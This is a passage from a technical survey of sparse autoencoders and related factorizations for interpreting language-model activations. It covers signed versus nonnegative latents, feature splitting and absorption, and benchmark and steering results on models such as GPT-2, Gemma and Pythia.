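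A signed latent could represent the same variable with one atom, using the code x − b. The penalty on the code's absolute value would again be lowest with b at the median, giving 0.5 for the first row of the table. So the penalty puts b in the middle of the range, and two atoms are needed because the codes must be nonnegative.

### Which latents can coexist

Real activations have many dimensions, and nobody can calculate the optimal dictionary for them directly. Dorrell instead derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet. The simplest concerns two latents, i and j, whose atoms are at an angle θ. Among the inputs on which latent i is off, at least one must satisfy:

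zⱼ / (average of zⱼ over all inputs) ≥ 1 − cos θ

While latent i is inactive, latent j must sometimes reach its average activation if the atoms are orthogonal, or twice that average if they are opposite.

In the earlier example of a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1, each latent averages 0.25 and reaches 1 while the other is off. This is four times the average, so the pair passes the test. In the example of a variable that is 0 on 70% of inputs and 1 on the rest, placing b between the two values forces a split. The lower latent then has the same positive value on 70% of inputs and is zero on the rest, so it reaches only 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times its average. The pair fails the test, which is the correct result because the variable doesn't need a pair.

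The full condition involves all the latents together. Each input on which latent i is off gives one point, whose coordinates are the latents' values divided by their averages. The convex hull of these points must contain the point whose coordinate for each latent is 1 − cos θ. As in the theory of firing rates, the condition depends on which combinations of values occur, not just on how the latents correlate. Dorrell notes that Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass derived an analogous condition for dictionary learning in 2010, and describes nonnegativity as a "common but non-essential choice".

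### Dogs and labradors

The condition explains feature splitting and feature absorption in SAEs. In feature splitting, a small SAE has a latent for a broad concept such as mathematics, while a larger one has latents for geometry and topology instead. In feature absorption, a broad latent remains but unexpectedly stays off for some inputs that fit its concept. For example, a latent for words that start with S may stay off for "short" because another latent represents both that word and its first letter.

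Suppose one latent represents dogs and another represents labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador latent is always zero when the dog latent is off. The condition then requires 0 ≥ 1 − cos θ, which is possible only if the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both latents in this form.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption and splitting. If the directions for "dog" and "labrador" are orthogonal and a labrador activates both with strength 1, using both latents incurs a penalty of 2. A single latent that points along their sum represents the labrador with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. In absorption, the labrador latent therefore contains the dog direction as well, and the dog latent fires only for other dogs. If every breed gets its own latent, the result is splitting.

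Categories that never overlap pass the test easily. If 1% of inputs are labradors, and each activates the labrador latent equally, the latent reaches 100 times its average while the latent for other dogs is off. So finding SAE latents for breeds but none for dogs in general is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept, because dictionary learning would remove the hierarchy even if the network had it.

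Features missing from the dictionary can also affect a latent's atom. If there is a dog latent but none for labradors, the dog latent can fire more strongly for labradors without becoming active on any new inputs. An optimal dog atom therefore has to include some of the labrador direction, even if the network represents the two concepts orthogonally. The name "dog" would then describe when the latent is active, but its atom would not be the network's pure dog direction.

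### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked whether these conditions hold in a real SAE, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The SAE had 24,576 latents, of which about 3,700 were active on more than 0.5% of tokens in a sample of about 65,000. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of these 3,700 latents violated the condition, and neither did any of the larger sets Dorrell tested, which had up to 100 latents.

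However, the pairwise test is easy to pass. When a latent that is active on 0.5% of tokens is active, its activation is typically 200 times its overall average. The condition never requires more than twice the average, so a single token with 1% of the typical activation is enough. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal, and even an optimal dictionary may not match the features that the network uses.

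Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations it was not trained on to show that the test can fail. Activations from layers 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 produced 146, 22, 0, 0 and 3 violating pairs, respectively. French and German Wikipedia and computer code also produced violations, while English Wikipedia did not.

The violations in French show how a hierarchy can arise from a change of data. One latent responded to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". In French text it was active so often that a latent for words like "as" and "like" never fired without it. In the English training data, the foreign-word latent was almost always off when such grammatical latents fired. Someone who looked only at the French data might mistake the grammatical latent for a special case of the foreign-word latent, although the SAE had learned no such relationship.

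### Rays and lines

Splitting and absorption can also occur with signed codes. In the labrador example, a signed dictionary could also reduce the total absolute code from 2 to 1.41 by adding an atom for the sum. More generally, because all atoms have length one, the triangle inequality implies that the absolute codes for an input x add up to at least its distance from the bias, ‖x − b‖, if the reconstruction is exact. They reach this minimum when a single atom points straight from b to x.

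With enough latents, an optimal dictionary therefore has one latent for every ray from b that passes through data. A wider SAE can keep splitting features until each of these rays has its own latent, which in the extreme case means one latent per data point. When the penalty is small, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data.

Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data. Only four latents became active, one for each arm. Two signed latents would have been enough, because each can cover both directions of a line. When the data has only one variable, the two rays that point in opposite directions from the median form the antipodal pair.

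So a penalty on activity leads to splitting and absorption with either kind of code, while nonnegativity can at most double the number of latents needed. Nonnegativity alone does not produce pairs, because without a penalty or limit on activity, one latent and a low enough bias could represent a dense variable perfectly.

### What the pairs represent

Sun and colleagues identified what some of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B do, and in several of their tests they treated an opposite pair as one signed quantity. Some latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. To find these, they projected the activations onto each atom instead of using the latents' nonnegative codes, because they suspected that the direction itself encodes the position. The projection can be positive or negative.

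Another pair of latents tracks the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain its prediction is. These latents lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. But just before the prediction, the model rescales its activation vector to a standard size, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks all the others. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair's direction, the entropy fell, but it fell much less when they kept the rescaling fixed. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction. A different pair reconstructed most of the first principal component, so PCA gives one signed axis where the SAE has two latents.

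Other pairs seem to mark the current topic of a text. In one text, one latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by steering. They removed the plane spanned by both latents from the activations, added one of the two directions, and let the model continue the text. Another language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled.

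For a pair of latents in layer 13, 81.5% of the judgments that changed after steering moved in the intended direction. The judge rated 2.9% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 70.4% when given examples from other texts. Neither latent seems to have a fixed topic that could label it, though Sun and colleagues could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

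The lines are not always certain. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random starts find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Because dense latents are often active together, sparsity does little to determine which axes the SAE finds within that subspace, and a latent may be a mixture of several directions that the model uses. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy combinations of sparse features, and they explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

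Still, the retraining test and the interventions suggest that at least some of the lines are real. The pairs disappear with signed codes, which suggests that the SAE imposes the split. But two opposite atoms can also stand for two separate features. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data in which the split was real, because opposite directions belonged to different features that never occurred together. A nonnegative SAE learned one atom per feature, while a signed SAE needed only half as many because it put both features of a pair on one axis.

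## Sparse autoencoders with signed latents

If an SAE with nonnegative codes needs two latents to represent both directions along a line, allowing negative codes should free one of them for other uses. Two designs allow negative codes. AbsTopK changes only which latents an SAE selects, while the Sign-Aware Gated SAE also changes how a latent switches on.

### From a penalty to an encoder

Xudong Zhu, Mohammad Mahdi Khalili and Zhihui Zhu, who proposed the first design in *AbsTopK* in October 2025, start from classical sparse coding. For a fixed dictionary D and bias b, the code c of an activation vector x should minimize:

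½‖x − Dc − b‖² + λR(c)

Here R is a sparsity penalty and λ is its weight. The proximal gradient method solves such problems by repeating a step with two parts. It first moves the code down the gradient of the squared error, ignoring the penalty. It then replaces the result u with a nearby code that also takes the penalty into account:

prox(u) = the v that minimizes ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v)

Suppose the method starts with a code of zeros and takes a step of size one. The gradient there is −Dᵀ(x − b), so u is Dᵀ(x − b), and the first step gives:

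c = prox(Dᵀx − Dᵀb)

An SAE encoder has the same form, but its matrix and bias are learned and need not equal Dᵀ and −Dᵀb. The function prox depends only on R, so each combination of penalty and sign rule gives its own encoder.

For the ReLU encoder, R is the sum of the codes, which must be nonnegative. Each entry can then be found separately by minimizing ½(v − u)² + λv over v ≥ 0. The derivative is zero at v = u − λ, and if that value is negative, the minimum is at v = 0. The solution is therefore ReLU(u − λ), and the trained bias can absorb λ.

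If R counts the nonzero codes instead, keeping an entry adds λ to the objective and setting it to zero adds u²/2. Keeping it is optimal only when u is at least √(2λ), which is the JumpReLU rule. If at most k codes may be nonzero, the optimum keeps the k largest entries, as TopK does, and sets any negative ones among them to zero.

Without the sign rule, erasing an entry costs u²/2 whether it is positive or negative. The best choice is then to keep the k entries with the largest absolute values, which is AbsTopK. The table applies all the rules to u = (3, −2.5, 1.2, −0.2), with λ = 0.5 and k = 2:

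| Sparsity rule | Nonnegative codes | Codes of either sign |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of absolute codes | ReLU: (2.5, 0, 0.7, 0) | soft threshold: (2.5, −2, 0.7, 0) |
| Penalty on the number of nonzero codes | JumpReLU: (3, 0, 1.2, 0) | two-sided JumpReLU: (3, −2.5, 1.2, 0) |
| At most k nonzero codes | TopK: (3, 0, 1.2, 0) | AbsTopK: (3, −2.5, 0, 0) |

The derivation separates the sign rule from the sparsity rule, but it doesn't show that any of these encoders finds the best code. A single step from zero finds the best code if the atoms are orthogonal and have length one, but the atoms can't all be orthogonal when there are more atoms than dimensions.

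In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the encoder's shortfall on artificial data with nonnegative codes. They kept a trained SAE's dictionary of about 3,000 atoms and optimized the codes separately for each input. This raised the variance explained from 81% to 92% for a TopK SAE and from 66% to 89% for a ReLU SAE. Encoder errors of this size could easily hide an effect of the sign constraint or be mistaken for one.

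### AbsTopK on four language models

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each SAE had 16 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions. The TopK and AbsTopK SAEs used the same k, about a tenth of the number of dimensions (for Gemma, 230 latents per token). AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error for most models and sparsity levels, and replacing the original activations with its reconstructions usually harmed the models' predictions least.

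They also ran six tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs, on two layers of each model. These are the averages over the eight layers, with higher scores better in every row:

| Test | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK | Layers where AbsTopK was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous biology knowledge | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 6 of 8 |
| Avoiding feature absorption | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 6 of 8 |
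| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 8 of 8 |
| Disabling one classifier but not others | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 8 of 8 |
| Changing one fact about an entity but not others | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 6 of 8 |
| Predicting labels from a few latents | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 6 of 8 |

AbsTopK came first in 40 of 48 comparisons, but the gap was small in all but two tests. In one of those two, which tests the removal of a spurious correlation, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The experimenter then zeroes latents related to gender and measures how much of the possible improvement the classifier achieves. Zeroing one signed latent removes both directions of an axis, while a nonnegative SAE may need two latents zeroed for the same effect. If the experimenter zeroes the same number of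 latents in each SAE, the test favours signed SAEs.

Zhu and colleagues used steering to try to make the models safer without making them less capable. The first number in each cell is accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the second is a safety score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The last column shows a supervised baseline, which gets its steering direction from labelled examples.

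| Model and layer | Unsteered | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.2 / 78.2 | 75.9 / 81.3 | 75.8 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.0 / 77.0 | 76.4 / 79.0 | 76.4 / 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 49.1 / 69.8 | 51.3 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.5 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 71.7 | 50.8 / 72.0 |

AbsTopK scored 0.4 to 3.1 points better than TopK on safety and 0.7 to 2.5 points better on general knowledge. Its scores were always within a point of the supervised baseline. These gaps are consistent but small, and the tables have no error bars.

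An experimenter can steer in both directions even with nonnegative codes, because setting a latent to a negative value moves the activations in the direction opposite its atom. The sign constraint matters for steering only because it affects which atoms training finds.

### Equal width and equal k

The comparison gives both SAEs the same number of atoms, which favours signed codes. A TopK SAE that also has the negative of every atom can reproduce an AbsTopK SAE exactly, because the k largest entries of the pre-activations u and −u together are the k largest absolute values of u. AbsTopK is therefore equivalent to a TopK SAE with twice as many atoms, half of which must be the negatives of the other half.

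With four atoms and k = 1, TopK can represent points on four rays and AbsTopK on eight. A TopK SAE with eight atoms also has eight rays, and each can point in any direction, but it has twice as many parameters. Zhu and colleagues did not train a TopK SAE with twice as many atoms, so their results can show that signed codes make better use of a given number of atoms, but not that nonnegative codes distort what an SAE finds.

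At equal width, signed codes should at least reconstruct better. Every nonnegative code is also a permissible signed code, so for any dictionary and any k, the best signed code fits at least as well. Yet Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite. They trained both kinds of SAE with 4,096 atoms and k = 40, using the same training procedure, on the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2:

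| Measure | Pythia-160M, TopK | Pythia-160M, AbsTopK | DINOv2, TopK | DINOv2, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Similarity of atoms between runs | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.836 | 0.862 |
| Overlap of active latents between runs | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.519 | 0.524 |

On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK also scored lower at removing a spurious correlation (0.330 against 0.381) and at disabling one classifier but not others (0.031 against 0.043). These were its two best tests in the earlier study. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the first test may favour TopK because, when codes can't be negative, a code of zero clearly means that a concept is absent. They suggest that differences in training may explain the disagreement about reconstruction. The studies also used different models, widths and values of k.

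Since the sign rule can't make the best fit worse, AbsTopK's higher error must come from its encoder or its training. One possible cause is interference between overlapping atoms. A TopK encoder can leave a latent inactive when its input is strongly negative, but an AbsTopK encoder must select it. A signed latent's weights must therefore keep its input close to zero whenever its feature is absent.

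Results on artificial data depend heavily on whether the codes used to generate the data are signed. Nelson and colleagues generated data from 4,096 known atoms with both positive and negative codes. The average similarity between the atoms found in different runs was 0.61 for TopK and 0.94 for AbsTopK. But a nonnegative SAE would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent each known atom and its opposite. When Choi and colleagues used nonnegative codes and 3,072 atoms, TopK recovered the true atoms with an average similarity of 0.98.

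On real activations, the clearest advantage of AbsTopK in this study is stability, at least on Pythia-160M. Nelson and colleagues explain that opposite atoms are identical except for sign, and that similar atoms make a sparse code harder to determine uniquely. Choi and colleagues improved stability while keeping the codes nonnegative. They optimized the codes for each input throughout training and added a penalty on similar atoms that were active together. Their dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six SAE designs, and their codes were 35.9% more consistent.

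### Two thresholds on one latent

Bartosz Wieciech and colleagues at Amazon Web Services designed the second kind of signed SAE in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their design builds on the gated SAE, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. This separation avoids shrinkage, the tendency of a penalty on the sum of the codes to make active codes too small.

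For a latent with atom d, the encoder first computes how far the activation vector extends along the atom, then a gate value:

t = dᵀ(x − b), π = αt + β

The code is:

- ReLU(g⁺t + m) if π > δ⁺
- −ReLU(−g⁻t + m) if π < −δ⁻
- 0 otherwise

Training sets the two thresholds δ⁺ and δ⁻, the two gains g⁺ and g⁻, and the offsets β and m. The latent stays off in the dead zone between the thresholds. If α, both gains and both thresholds are one and the offsets are zero, the latent maps t = 0.5 to 0, t = 2 to 2 and t = −2 to −2. Soft thresholding with the same threshold would shrink the last two values to 1 and −1, which the gate avoids.

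Much of this flexibility was unnecessary. Two different thresholds are equivalent to one symmetric threshold with a shifted β, and using one gain for both sides left reconstruction almost unchanged. The method does need a second reconstruction term that trains the gate directly. Without it, only about two latents per token were active, and 98% of latents were dead, meaning they never fired.

### The width formula and its test

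Wieciech and colleagues estimate how many latents the design saves. Suppose a nonnegative SAE needs H latents for H features, and a fraction p of these features form exactly opposite pairs. The signed SAE needs one latent per pair and one for each remaining feature:

H(1 − p) + Hp/2 = H(1 − p/2)

If the share p of features that belong to pairs of opposites is 20%, signed latents reduce the width by 10%. Halving the width requires every feature to have an opposite. Each signed latent has three extra parameters, while each atom in the paper's models has 2,048 entries, so the design saves parameters once p exceeds about 0.3%.

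They tested the idea on artificial data with a control of double width. The data had 128 lines, and features could take positive or negative values on each:

| SAE | Latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Gated, nonnegative | 128 | 0.01298 |
| Gated, nonnegative | 256 | 0.00996 |
| Sign-aware | 128 | 0.00996 |

With 128 latents, the nonnegative SAE represented mainly the positive sides, but with 256 it fitted as well as the signed SAE. In this case, the constraint increased the number of latents needed for an equally good fit.

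On real models, they compared a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 latents against gated SAEs with 32,768 and 16,384. The models were Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and the activations came from the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream of a middle layer. The table gives the sign-aware SAE's result minus the gated SAE's, with about 64 active latents per token:

| Model and site | Variance explained, against double width | Dead share, against double width | Variance explained, against equal width | Dead share, against equal width |
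|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | −0.735 | +0.017 | −0.476 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −0.349 | −0.008 | −0.262 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −0.543 | +0.0001 | −0.019 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | −0.820 | +0.013 | −0.518 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −0.622 | −0.006 | −0.568 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.413 | −0.002 | +0.102 |

The sign-aware SAE matched the double-width one to within about 0.02 at every site, but the double-width SAE made little use of its extra width. At the MLP of Pythia-1B, about 74% of its latents were dead, which left roughly 8,600 in use, while the signed SAE used almost all of its 16,384. The comparison on real activations is therefore much weaker evidence about signs than the one on artificial data, where the wider SAE could use its extra latents.

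Signed latents may die less often because inputs in either direction can activate them, but avoiding dead latents does not guarantee a good fit. At the same MLP, AbsTopK had no dead latents and explained 67% of the variance, compared with 71% for a nonnegative gated SAE of the same width. Wieciech and colleagues also adjusted the sign-aware SAE's initial thresholds for each site, which may have improved its results.

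At full width, with 32,768 latents, the sign-aware SAE worked at five of the six sites but failed on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. With 64 active latents per token, its reconstruction error there was 1.15, compared with less than about 0.01 for every other method. In the worst run, the variance explained was −4.3, far worse than always predicting the mean.

The collapse began within a few steps of when the thresholds started to train. Many half-width runs collapsed too, so width was not the cause. No run collapsed when training reset the thresholds of dead latents each time it revived them. The successful half-width SAE at this site had used these resets and the full-width one had not, so the collapse is weak evidence about signed codes or wide dictionaries in general.

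### What the two sides of a latent mean

Wieciech and colleagues motivated their design with pairs such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". After submitting the paper, they checked whether the latents had learned such pairs. They sampled 150 latents that were active on both sides, 25 from each site, and collected 12 pieces of text for each side. Two language models, which were not told which method a latent came from, described each side and then judged how the two sides were related.

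| Pairs of text sets | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a sign-aware latent | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two nearly opposite latents of a nonnegative SAE | 63% |
| Two latents paired at random | 65% |

Of the 135 sign-aware latents on which the judges agreed, only two (1.5%) had sides with clearly opposite meanings. One distinguished concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones. No random pairs had clearly opposite meanings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

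The judges recognized a relation only 75% of the time when both sets of texts came from the same side of one latent, and they could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the latents. But they correctly labelled all four clear examples of opposites that the team had included as a check, so they would probably have noticed if such pairs had been common. The result for nonnegative SAEs means that most of their nearly opposite latents were not two halves of a meaningful axis either.

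The same latents looked very different when Wieciech and colleagues intervened on them. They changed one latent's code in steps from strongly negative to strongly positive, recorded how the probability of every possible next token shifted, and scored how opposite the shifts were at the two extremes. A score of 1 means the two ends have exactly opposite effects, and a negative score means they change the output in similar ways.

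Sign-aware latents averaged 0.83, and AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Random directions scored between −0.49 and −0.35, because moving either way along them mostly damaged the predictions. Pairs of nearly opposite latents from a nonnegative SAE scored between −0.71 and −0.38.

A signed latent thus works as a two-way control, even when its two sides fire on unrelated texts. A language model computes next-token scores by rescaling the residual stream and multiplying it by a matrix, so part of any direction's effect on the scores is linear. Through this linear part, moving backwards along the direction lowers the scores that moving forwards raises, whether or not the tokens raised and the tokens lowered have opposite meanings.

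Two exactly opposite atoms would allow the same edits as one signed latent, so the pair and the signed latent should score the same at matched strengths. The pairs' low scores suggest that their atoms were not opposite enough, or that the edits differed in size. They don't show that splitting a line into two latents destroys the control.

### Unrelated features on one line

A possible reason for the audit's result is that networks themselves place unrelated features in opposite directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a small network stores more features than it has dimensions. It compresses a vector x of features into fewer numbers and then tries to recover them:

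h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. With two features and one dimension, the network can use W = [1, −1] and b = 0. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then h = 1 and the outputs are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0. If only the second is active, with value 1, then h = −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. The network reconstructs the input exactly in both cases because the ReLU removes the negative interference. If both features are fully active, they cancel, and the network outputs two zeros.

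Putting two features in opposite directions works well when features are rare. If each is active 5% of the time, independently, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, then, leaving biases aside, ignoring the second feature gives an average squared error of 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Putting the features in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, so the average falls to 0.05²/3, or about 0.0008, which is 20 times smaller. A linear network gains nothing from this arrangement because it can't remove the interference.

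In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave networks with 30 dimensions 400 independent, equally important features. Over a wide range of sparsity levels, the networks stored about two features per dimension, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along the same line. The paired features were otherwise unrelated. Elhage and colleagues thought some of the geometry might be peculiar to their toy model, so the result is evidence that networks can pack features this way, but not that language models often do.

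If a language model does pack features like this, a signed SAE will merge them. It reconstructs the activations just as well with one latent as with two, but the latent's name has to cover two unrelated things. Steering can also go wrong. Someone who suppresses the first feature by setting its latent to a negative value will introduce the second. (The same happens if one gives a nonnegative latent a negative value.)

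A signed SAE may also merge features that are not exactly opposite. Wieciech and colleagues calculated the loss for two equally important features that are never active together. If the cosine between their directions is c ≤ 0, representing both with a single line loses at least (1 + c)/2 of their squared size. This minimum is zero for exact opposites and half for orthogonal features. Elhage and colleagues found networks that arranged five features in a plane as a regular pentagon. Non-adjacent features in the pentagon are 144 degrees apart, so a signed SAE with a narrow dictionary might merge two of them, since this would lose only about 10%.

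Nonnegative SAEs can have trouble with packed features too. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network that kept 22 features in eight dimensions, then a nonnegative TopK SAE with 128 atoms. The SAE recovered all 22 by the usual test, which compares directions and ignores their sign. But for two of them, the matching atom never fired when the feature was present.

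Bal traced such failures to pairs of opposite features. One atom can match both features in a pair, but as a nonnegative latent it fires for only one. Adding or subtracting the atom still steered the feature it failed to detect. A signed latent could detect both features, as long as the user read its positive and negative values separately.

### When an axis is real

The strongest candidates for signed latents are quantities that vary in two directions, such as sentiment. A model may use one direction to represent how positive or negative a text is, and separate latents for praise and criticism would then hide that they are two ends of the same scale. Zhu and colleagues give sentiment and gender as examples and show an AbsTopK latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Such latents therefore exist, but the audit suggests that they are rare,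 at least in the two models and at the sparsity it covered.

Sparsity can prevent an SAE from finding an axis even when its codes are signed. Suppose a model represents "man" as a person direction plus a gender direction, and "woman" as the person direction minus the gender direction. If the two directions are orthogonal and have length one, the vectors for the two words are also orthogonal, each with length √2, even though the words are opposite in gender.

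As with dogs and labradors, sparsity then favours a separate latent for each word over a person latent combined with a signed gender latent. The gender latent becomes worthwhile if almost every input concerns a person, because the decoder's bias can supply the person direction. It is also worthwhile if the dictionary is too narrow for a separate latent for every pair such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress", since one gender latent can serve all the pairs. Whether a signed SAE learns an axis therefore depends on its width and its data as well as on the network.

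Geometry alone doesn't show whether two opposite directions represent one quantity. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to represent features that never occur together as opposite directions. Praise and criticism seldom occur in the same phrase, so a network might store them as two separate features in opposite directions just to save space.

The cases differ in how later layers respond to position along the line. In the toy network, the output for the first feature is zero for every negative value of h. A later unit that uses sentiment as a single quantity would respond over the whole range, including to the difference between mild and severe criticism. Researchers could look for such units by moving the activations along a latent's atom and recording how individual neurons respond. The interventions on sign-aware latents measured only the final output.

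## Semi-nonnegative factorization of language-model neurons

Shafran and colleagues used semi-NMF to build features from an MLP's own neurons, whereas SAEs usually learn directions that need not correspond to any particular neurons. In semi-NMF, a feature can raise some neurons and lower others, but its coefficient can't be negative. Their results compare well with those of SAEs, but SAEs have the same sign constraints, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of those constraints.

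### Two earlier factorizations

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, had already combined nonnegative codes with signed atoms. They applied sparse coding to BERT, an older transformer with 12 layers. Each layer adds its output to what came before, so they fitted a single dictionary to the hidden vectors of all the layers.

Yun and colleagues used the shared dictionary to follow a feature through the network. One feature responded to the word "left" equally strongly for every meaning in the input layer, but by layer 4 it was much stronger when "left" was a verb. A classifier that used only this feature's code recognized the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The comparison favors the feature, because its classifier learned from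 labelled examples of this one word, while the fine-tuned model had learned to label every word. Yun and colleagues did not try signed codes.

Ecco, a tool for inspecting language models, applies plain NMF to MLP neurons. According to its *NMF* documentation, Ecco stacks the neurons of all layers into one matrix, with a column for each token of a text. DistilGPT2, a small model, has more than 18,000 neurons, which a user might reduce to 32 components. Plain NMF can't handle negative activations, so Ecco first sets them to zero. In GPT-2 models, which use GELU, this removes only small values, though possibly many of them. In models with gated neurons, it would also remove large negative activations.

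### Neurons of both signs

An MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the matching column of the MLP's second weight matrix W_out, then:

MLP output = W_out a = Σ aᵢvᵢ

A negative activation therefore subtracts the neuron's vector from the residual stream, and setting it to zero changes what the layer does.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation is a matter of convention. Reversing the signs of vᵢ and of the weights in the neuron's linear projection reverses the sign of every activation of that neuron but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Requiring atoms to have nonnegative entries would thus make the factorization depend on an arbitrary choice. Semi-NMF allows atoms to have negative entries, and its codes stay the same after the reversal.

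Each atom d is a pattern over neurons, and the second weight matrix converts it into a direction in the residual stream:

f = W_out d

Suppose three neurons have the output vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and an atom has the entries (2, 0, −1). The atom's direction is 2·(1,0) − (1,1) = (1,−1). This conversion is linear, so the nonnegative codes that rebuild the activations from the atoms also rebuild the MLP's output from the directions. However, the fit minimizes error in the activations, so an error in a neuron's activation counts the same whether its output vector is tiny or large.

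### The alternating updates

Ding and colleagues fit semi-NMF by alternating between the dictionary and the codes. The dictionary has no sign constraint, so ordinary least squares gives the best one for fixed codes:

D ← XCᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹

The codes need a multiplicative rule that keeps them nonnegative even when X and D contain negative numbers. The rule splits each matrix into its positive part [M]₊ and the absolute value of its negative part [M]₋:

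C ← C ⊗ √( ([DᵀX]₊ + [DᵀD]₋C) ⊘ ([DᵀX]₋ + [DᵀD]₊C) )

The denominator minus the numerator of the ratio under the square root is the gradient of half the squared error, so a code grows when increasing it would reduce the error and shrinks when decreasing it would. If all the entries are nonnegative, the ratio is the one in Lee and Seung's rule for NMF, and the square root makes the step smaller.

For example, take the fixed atom (1,−1) and the data point (3,−1). The best code is 2. Starting from 1, the updates give 1.41, then 1.68, and continue towards 2. For the opposite data point, (−3,1), the best unrestricted code would be −2. The numerator is zero, so the first update sets the code to zero.

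Ding and colleagues proved that the updates never increase the error. They constructed a convex function that is never below the error and equals it at the current codes, and each update moves the codes to that function's minimum. But a code that reaches zero stays there, even if a later dictionary would make it useful. Gillis and Kumar list this among the drawbacks, along with slow convergence and no guarantee of ending at a stationary point, where no small permissible change would lower the error to first order. They prefer to solve for one row of codes at a time, which has a closed-form solution. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even with a single atom, so no efficient method is likely to find the best solution in every case.

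Shafran and colleagues started from random values and used the multiplicative updates. At each training step, they also zeroed all but the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values in each atom. In Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves about 140 of 14,336 neurons per atom. For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons per layer, they kept 5%. Zeroing entries can raise the error, and Ding and colleagues' proof does not cover it.

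This factorization limits how many neurons make up a feature, whereas an SAE limits how many features are active on a token. The two kinds of sparsity are not interchangeable, since Hoyer found that on faces, sparse atoms favoured parts and sparse codes favoured wholes.

### Matching features to new sentences

Shafran and colleagues used a small dataset of 200 sentences, with 10 sentences generated by GPT-4o-mini for each of 20 concepts. They factorized the activations of these sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small into 100, 200, 300 or 400 features per layer.

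To test a feature, they showed GPT-4o-mini the contexts with the highest codes and asked for a description. Two features in Llama, for instance, responded to the word "resonate" and to implementing or establishing something. The model then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the atom and the activations of any token. The score compares the averages:

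score = log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences)

With 100 features, more than 75% scored above zero, compared with about half expected for features unrelated to their descriptions. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, a ratio of about 20 if the logarithm is natural. It was 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer tested. Using more features generally raised the scores, but in layer 12 of Gemma it lowered them. GPT-2 showed similar trends, including high scores in the first layer.

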